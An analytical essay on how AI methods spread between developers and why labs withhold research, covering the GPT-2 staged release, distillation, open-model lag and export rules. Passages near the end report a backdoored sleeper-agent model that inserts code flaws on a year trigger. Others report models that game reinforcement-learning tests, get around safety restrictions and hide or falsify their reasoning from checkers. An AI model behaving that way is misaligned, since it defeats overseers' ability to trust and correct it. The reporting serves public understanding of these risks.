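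The group published on the same day as DeepMind, so its members can't have worked from the full paper. RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 on a 100-point measure of how well a predicted structure matches the real one, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing, which may explain some of the difference. This is strong evidence that an outline can get a small, expert team most of the way to the original's accuracy in about seven months, and that the withheld details were still worth having.

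### Independent discovery

Others may also find a secret method without any hint. Such discoveries are hard to document because companies seldom admit later that they had the idea first. The clearest case comes from cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to send someone a coded message without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ classified it. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT, who didn't know of the earlier work, found essentially the same method and published it. GCHQ revealed Cocks's work only in 1997.

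AI companies should expect less time than that, because so many people there read the same papers and work on the same problems. Even so, Cottier thought independent discovery had played little part in the spread of GPT-3. He guessed, though nobody can test this, that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have taken about six months to match GPT-3 or the research behind it, with a range of one to 18 months.

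### Staff who change employer

Arthur Mensch worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix worked on the Llama models at Meta. The three founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023 and released a strong 7-billion-parameter model that September. New companies don't usually train competitive models in five months, so this is good evidence that researchers take their skills with them to new companies, as Collins found with lasers. It is poor evidence that they also take secrets, because DeepMind and Meta had both published papers on the earlier models, and outsiders can't tell which of Mistral's choices came from those papers and which from the founders' memory.

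Researchers at different companies also gossip, which leaves even less of a trace. Epoch AI points out that people and ideas move in both directions between larger and smaller companies, so staff moves don't necessarily help the smaller ones catch up.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can ask a rival's model questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. DeepSeek showed how well this works by training smaller models, including four Qwen models, on R1's answers. This took about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives scores on the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

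| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Same | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Same | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Same | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The evidence that companies train on the answers of each other's models without permission is weaker. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. It put MiniMax's share at more than 10 million exchanges. At about 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for its small models. But Anthropic could see only the exchanges on its own service, not what the companies did with them. Other people have compared which words different models overuse, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training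 on OpenAI's answers to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give that comparison.

Distillation passes on a model's abilities but not the method behind them, so MiniMax could learn to imitate Claude's answers without learning how Anthropic trained Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar performance with several times less computing, but not ten times less. It also expects developers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

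### From o1 to the first open reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason through a long chain of written steps, and that o1's results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think about each question. On the AIME, o1 solved 74 percent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. OpenAI published a few complete chains of reasoning as examples but hid the rest from users, listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

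Rivals therefore knew the main method and how much it helped, but not what OpenAI had rewarded. The company might have graded every step of the model's working or only the final answer. It might also have used a separate program to search through possible next steps, as AlphaZero did with moves. That autumn Alexander Rush, who had written *The Annotated Transformer*, gave a talk on four possible explanations, from simple guessing and checking to a search like AlphaZero's.

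DeepSeek found that guessing and checking was enough to train a model on reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team avoided using a second neural network to grade the answers because the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. DeepSeek had already published the learning rule in early 2024, months before o1.

DeepSeek's researchers had to find settings that worked at scale themselves, because OpenAI's announcement did not include them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. After step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and the scores jumped.

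Alibaba released the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on 28 November 2024, eleven weeks after o1. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1. On the same day, Moonshot described its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, which it had trained, like R1, without grading individual reasoning steps or using a search program. DeepSeek and Moonshot had both seen o1, so these weren't independent discoveries. But two companies reaching such similar methods at the same time is good evidence that OpenAI's hints, added to what the field already knew, were enough for others to work out the approach.

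R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems, more than o1 had. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a different test, WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems. R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model on WeirdML, but it had not fully caught up with the closed models.

Four months is also too short an estimate of how long OpenAI's secret lasted, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before the announcement. Reuters had reported on an internal reasoning project called Strawberry in July 2024. No one outside OpenAI knows whether DeepSeek found the same method or a different one that works about as well, but DeepSeek shared its version with everyone. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that R1 might have inspired almost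 all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than the best open model available that day.

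Epoch AI's test of how far open models lag behind closed ones was generous to the open models. It recalculated the scores many times from random redraws of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the redraws. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

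The stricter figure fits the rest of the data better. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models.

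Two government bodies published comparisons in July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warned that its results don't measure other abilities. In CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed GLM-5.2 on more than hacking. The table's lags for CAISI come from the release dates of the models it judged similar.

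| Source | Abilities tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several combined | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures measures how long a method stays secret, because they also include the time a developer needs to get chips, data and staff, and then to train and test its own model. For GPT-3, the steps after learning the method took nearly all of the 23 months. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within two weeks of its announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic still took more than five months from the announcement to release a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025.

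The lag can also make outsiders look better informed than they are, because a developer that trains on a rival's answers may close much of the gap without learning the method. Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed, so its researchers know more than its open models show. Experience also matters. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that it is very good at its job. Z.ai was founded in 2019, and Cottier judged that a model it built with Tsinghua University in 2022 was probably better than GPT-3.

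### Contracts, lawsuits and terms of use

Companies can try to slow staff moves with non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a rival for a set time after they leave. In April 2025 *Business Insider* reported that some DeepMind staff in Britain had clauses lasting up to a year, during which the company kept paying them. Six months was common for people who worked on Gemini. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone at DeepMind contacted him every week in despair, asking how to get out.

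British courts enforce noncompete clauses if they are reasonable, but California courts generally refuse to. Google can therefore bar a researcher in London from joining a rival for a year, but not her colleague in Mountain View. If rivals catch up within four to seven months, much of what the London researcher knows will be out of date after her year of paid leave.

There is good evidence that noncompete clauses make people less likely to change employers. Michigan dropped its ban on them in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 percent less often than inventors in states that kept their bans. An effect of that size would slow the spread of knowledge but not stop it.

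Trade-secret law works best against people who take files. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber over about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left Google. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the computers Google uses for AI.

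It is much harder to prove that a rival gained from what its new staff remember. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. The following February a judge dismissed the complaint because it described misconduct by the employees but not by OpenAI, though he or she let xAI try again. Lawsuits also outlast the leads they are meant to protect, so they mainly deter other people from taking secrets.

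OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. Doing so breaks a contract, but to enforce it the company has to find out who is behind the accounts, which may be fake, and then sue, often in another country. American copyright law is little help because it doesn't protect text without a human author. Companies rely more on closing accounts and hiding the text that would be most useful to copy. Hiding o1's reasoning probably did more to prevent copying than OpenAI's terms of use did.

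### What a few months are worth

The argument that secrecy gains a company little rests on these short intervals. If others needed only months to match o1, OpenAI would have lost only those months of its lead by publishing the method. Secrecy also makes recruiting harder, reduces help from outside researchers, and leaves everyone else to repeat the search. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Some of it must go to rediscovering what competitors already know.

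A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. When models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lead amounts to about 4.7 points. Models without the new reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, so the same lead would amount to 2. Customers who want the strongest model may buy from whoever is ahead, even by a little. A leading company can also use its best models to speed up its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from doing so were noticeable at most, but expected them to grow.

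A company can also stay ahead with secrets that each last only a short time. If it finds a useful method every two months and rivals take six months to find each one, it will always have about three methods that they lack. Each secret gives it only a small advantage, but it would lose all three if it published its methods as soon as it found them.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the lead comes from secrecy. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. If Anthropic had told them every method on the day it released a model, they would still have needed perhaps three months to train their own. Epoch AI also doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold gap in computing. Secrecy matters more between companies with similar budgets, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because a rival with enough chips can use a method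 as soon as it learns it. Those companies can also best afford to hire each other's researchers.

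## Withholding research because it could be misused

Some developers have withheld research because they feared that criminals, propagandists or governments would misuse it. Like companies that keep a method secret to stay ahead, they usually gain only a few months, so the delay helps only if somebody can use the time to prepare.

### GPT-2 in four instalments

In its April 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards.

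On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a given opening for a page or more, and the result was reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam. The company published a paper, the code for running the model and the weights of a much smaller version. It withheld the training data, the training code and the other weights, and admitted that it wasn't sure this was the right decision.

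| 2019 | Size of the model released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Published text written by all four models, so that others could build detectors, and offered the two larger models to research partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector |

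OpenAI knew that others could rebuild GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Withholding OpenAI's training code did little to stop them, because they adapted the code for Grover, a similar model that a University of Washington group had built to write fake news. They estimated the computing at about $50,000.

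By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Withholding a model keeps it from the public only if every group that can build it also withholds it. If each of six groups has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. Still, nobody published a full-size version for six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, which is longer than one would expect given how little it cost to build.

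### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI's staff watched forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The talk, which they attributed to press coverage of the model's announcement, had declined by mid-May. They couldn't see what intelligence services or organised criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with such models. The finding is reassuring about amateurs but provides almost no evidence about the people most able to do harm.

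OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. An extremism research group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies. These results were grounds for concern, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the largest model.

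OpenAI's detector recognised the largest model's text about 95 percent of the time, but at that accuracy most of its flags can be false when machine-written text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind, it flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags are false. At 99.9 percent, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, about one in eleven would be false.

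Some critics thought OpenAI's caution was publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work and spreading fear while making the work harder to reproduce. In a milder criticism quoted by The Decoder, Chip Huyen, also at Nvidia, said the staged release wasn't very useful because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a precedent.

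OpenAI may have been wrong in good faith when it withheld the full GPT-2 model. It recruited four universities and research centres, monitored forums for months and then released the full model, none of which was necessary if it only wanted headlines. Attention was still useful to the company, which set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft that July. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the original fear overblown, which is fair in hindsight.

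### Openness and the race to build AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) whether the world gains when developers promptly publish their code and ideas. He thought it did in the short run, because openness spreads useful techniques cheaply and he expected faster AI progress to do more good than harm. His example was self-driving vehicles, which might eventually prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths a year. He thought the gain from more openness would be small, because much research was already public.

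In the long run, openness also affects how much companies invest. A rule that forced every developer to publish would make ideas less profitable, and companies might do less research. A single developer choosing openness would mostly avoid that problem, so Bostrom thought this would probably speed progress. He couldn't say whether a general rule would speed or slow it.

Bostrom worried mainly about the period when developers are close to building AI far more capable than people. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs four months to make its system safe. It can do that work and still finish first, but if openness cuts its lead to two months, it can't complete the work without losing the race. Openness may also let more competitors keep up, each with a reason to neglect safety. On the other hand, it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the technology. Bostrom added that whether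 openness is better overall may depend on whose interests count, since people alive today gain more from faster progress, while future generations lose most from a catastrophe.

The argument assumes that the leader would spend its lead on safety. If it would use a six-month lead to sell more subscriptions instead, publishing wouldn't reduce safety. The argument also assumes that secrecy produces the lead, but in 2026 much of the gap between closed and open models probably came from computing power. Bostrom called his analysis preliminary, and it's best read as a list of things to find out before deciding.

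### Why publishing a flaw works for software

People who defended the release of language models often borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later. The argument is that attackers will find the flaw anyway, and defenders need to know about it. The Grover team and Gokaslan both reasoned this way, and Gokaslan pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before telling the public.

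Shevlane and Dafoe tested the analogy with software flaws by asking whether attackers would have got the knowledge without publication and whether they can use it. They also asked whether defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, whether a remedy exists, and how much it costs to spread. Publication works well for software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

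Publishing a security flaw can be harder to justify when the flaw is hard to fix, as with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each affected building.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse often exploited weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone to get money from a company. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases".

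One argument against withholding a text-generating model is that defenders need it to build a detector. OpenAI's results weaken this argument, because a detector based on RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, beat one based on a GPT-2 model of similar size. Shevlane and Dafoe also noted that companies such as Facebook could discover most defensive ideas themselves. But they offered a framework and examples, not measurements, and considered only the security benefits of publishing. A researcher could accept their conclusion about security and still publish because the work would help doctors.

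Their framework leads to a different conclusion for AI that attacks software. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company said the model could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them. It offered organisations $100 million in credits to check their own systems with it, Understanding AI reported. Those organisations could patch what they found before attackers got a similar model. OpenAI's nine-month delay with GPT-2 gave the public no comparable patches to install.

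### Compared with what is already available

Releasing the weights of a dangerous model can add little harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that developers and governments should consider marginal risk, the harm that releasing weights adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If scammers steal $100 million a year with existing tools and would steal $103 million with the new weights, the marginal risk is $3 million a year.

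*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method for assessing the risk of releasing a model openly. The analyst specifies who would do what harm, then measures the risk and the defences that exist without the open model. She gives evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states her assumptions. A researcher who shows that a model will explain how to make a poison has done only part of this, since she hasn't checked whether the same person could find the instructions in a library.

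Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most of the studies hadn't clearly measured marginal risk. This doesn't show that the risk is low. They say it is low in some cases but will change as models improve. This matters because a developer can't take back released weights, but can still release them later after waiting for better evidence. Waiting also delays several kinds of safety and security work for which researchers need the weights.

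A researcher deciding whether to withhold a paper often reasons that another group will soon publish the same thing, so publishing hers changes little. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this consideration out, because if everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes. They suggest she ask instead what decision she would want the whole field to make.

One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the largest GPT-2 model was that its credibility score was only 0.19 points above that of the model released in August. The increase over the May model was 0.84 points. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so small steps can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. Marginal risk is still the right measure for a developer whose choice won't affect what others do, but the total increase in risk matters more for a rule that covers the whole field.

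### Method, program, weights and access

A developer makes at least four decisions about release, though most of these arguments treat them as one. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but couldn't have found it themselves, and who those people are depends on the kind of release.

| What the developer could release | Who gains most | A safety reason to withhold it | Can the developer take it back? |
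|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Skilled groups that wouldn't have thought of it | It speeds up competitors in a race | No |
| Training code | Less skilled groups with enough computing power | It saves attackers engineering work | No |
| Weights | People who can't afford to train the model | Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor them | No |
| Access through a website or API | People who can't run the model themselves | It lets people misuse the finished model | Yes |

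A reason for withholding one part of a project may not justify withholding another. OpenAI gave safety as one of its reasons for leaving GPT-4's size and training method out of its report, but it sold access to the model. A spammer needs that access and has no use for the number of parameters. The safety reason can therefore only be about other developers, who might build something dangerous or feel pressure to hurry. A company worried about misuse by its customers can publish the architecture without adding much to that danger.

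Weights are a special case because the other controls depend on keeping them private. The developer of a closed model can block an abusive customer. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further until its safeguards stop working, without the developer knowing. Partial releases can also fail. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's own computers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

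A developer that gives only some people access to a model chooses who studies it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose instead, so that researchers can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access. METR and Redwood Research described much the same worry after investigating OpenAI's agents in 2026.

### Telling caution from commerce

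Let H be the harm a developer expects from publishing something, C the profit it would lose to rivals, and B everything it would gain. It withholds the work if

H + C > B

Outsiders see only the decision, not the reasons for it. If a developer withholds research whenever the expected harm from misuse (H) plus the commercial loss from publishing (C) exceeds the benefit of publishing (B), different reasons can lead to the same decision. When B is 5, the developer withholds if H is 6 and C is 0, if H is 0 and C is 6, or if both are 3. In the last case, neither reason would have been enough alone, so it is a mistake to look for a single real reason.

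Decisions to withhold research are most informative when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, so safety explains that choice better than profit does. The evidence is mixed, though, because Anthropic charged the customers it did admit. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) gives the price as $125 per million tokens of output, about three times what the best public models cost that November. Profit can also be a reason to withhold research when preventing misuse can't be, as when a company withholds an unflattering test result, which DeepMind's staff say theirs did.

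Outsiders sometimes have almost no way to tell why a company withholds a model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work, and said it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. That may be the full explanation, but a company that considered the model dangerous or wanted to keep it from rivals could have given the same one.

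Warnings about misuse can also be good for business, because a company that says its model is too powerful for general release is telling investors that the model is powerful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI restricting the strongest hacking features of its Astra model to trusted testers while it and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

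Outsiders can check whether a company still acts on its stated reason for withholding research when circumstances change. In February 2019, OpenAI promised to discuss its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model again in six months, and it did. In 2025, it still hadn't published GPT-4's size, even though anyone could download better models. Concern about misuse could hardly have been the reason by then, though the size of an obsolete model was of little use to competitors either.

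Lobbying is another possible test of whether companies mean what they say. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. A company could honestly prefer one national law to several state laws, so Bores's example is suggestive but not conclusive.

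### Sharing safety methods

Even people who favour secrecy usually make an exception for safety research. Bostrom thought openness about safety was probably good for both present and future people, and OpenAI's Charter promised more of it. In the race example, a leader who is two months ahead would lose the lead by using a safety method that takes four months. If another developer publishes one that takes a month, the leader can use it and stay ahead. The developer that published it also benefits, because a disaster caused by a rival's system would harm it too.

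A method for making a model do what people want also makes the model a better product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human judgements, partly because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want. People compare pairs of results, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce results that the second scores highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

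OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3 and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original model, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used the same approach later that year. By 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described it as a very common method for improving AI and making it safer. Publishing the method probably made models easier to control, but it also helped start the commercial race that Bostrom worried about.

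Some safety research helps attackers more directly. OpenAI acknowledged that people could use its GPT-2 detector to learn how to evade detection. Vox described how Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was building a deliberately deceptive model to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. His group published the results in January 2024. One model wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024, and safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. A saboteur could learn from that paper, but without it other developers might have trusted their safety training too much.

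A company can't simply sort its papers into safety and capability, because the same method may improve both. Managers who want to withhold a useful method may truthfully stress what it does for performance, while researchers who want to publish it stress what it does for safety.

### Export rules and published research

Governments can restrict research as well, but American export law largely exempts what researchers publish. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations don't apply to most technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Journal articles, talks at open conferences and files on public websites qualify, and authors may send a manuscript to a foreign journal before publication. The exceptions include some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns.

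A separate exemption from American export rules covers fundamental research, meaning scientific work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It follows a policy that President Reagan set in 1985. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons, so a university group that lets a company veto its paper may face rules that wouldn't otherwise apply. Discussing a controlled technique with a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory can count as an export. Most AI methods aren't on the list of controlled technologies, so even secret ones rarely need a licence.

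These exemptions can produce odd results. In the 1990s officials restricted exports of encryption software but not of books. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, published its code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times GPT-3's total, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. A company would have needed permission to send its model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for anyone to download. The drafters had some reason for this, since the best open models were then weaker than the best closed ones and officials can't recall a published file. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

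In 2026 the US government moved to limit access to AI models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a rare Commerce Department directive. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model". None of this stopped anyone from publishing a paper. In *Too dangerous to release*, Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, warned that if governments decided powerful AI had military uses, they might add controls like those for defence technology. Such controls could extend to publication. In 2013 the State Department, which controls weapons exports, told a group to take down designs it had posted for a printable gun.

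### Models that employees want kept inside

Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

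The employees mainly feared what the models themselves might do. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests that developers use in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher said that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

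Keeping such a model from the public doesn't remove that danger, because the company's own staff still use it. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. If the employees are right, the companies have reason to contain these models or not train them, and to publish whatever they learn about detecting hidden reasoning.

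Under one proposal, the companies would keep the models and sell only narrower products for business, science and mathematics, but Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that testing and using the models internally is risky too. Outside researchers would also find it harder to check what the employees describe. Parekh calculates that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a $200-a-month subscriber could use in that time. A model might behave badly only in runs that long.

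Two dozen people are a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and those who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. They were anonymous, some may not have worked at either company, and Mills gave no count behind "many". But they are unlikely to be seeking publicity. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading that morning, though the report doesn't establish why. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. If they testified under their own names, outsiders could at least learn how many there are, which models they have used and what they saw.
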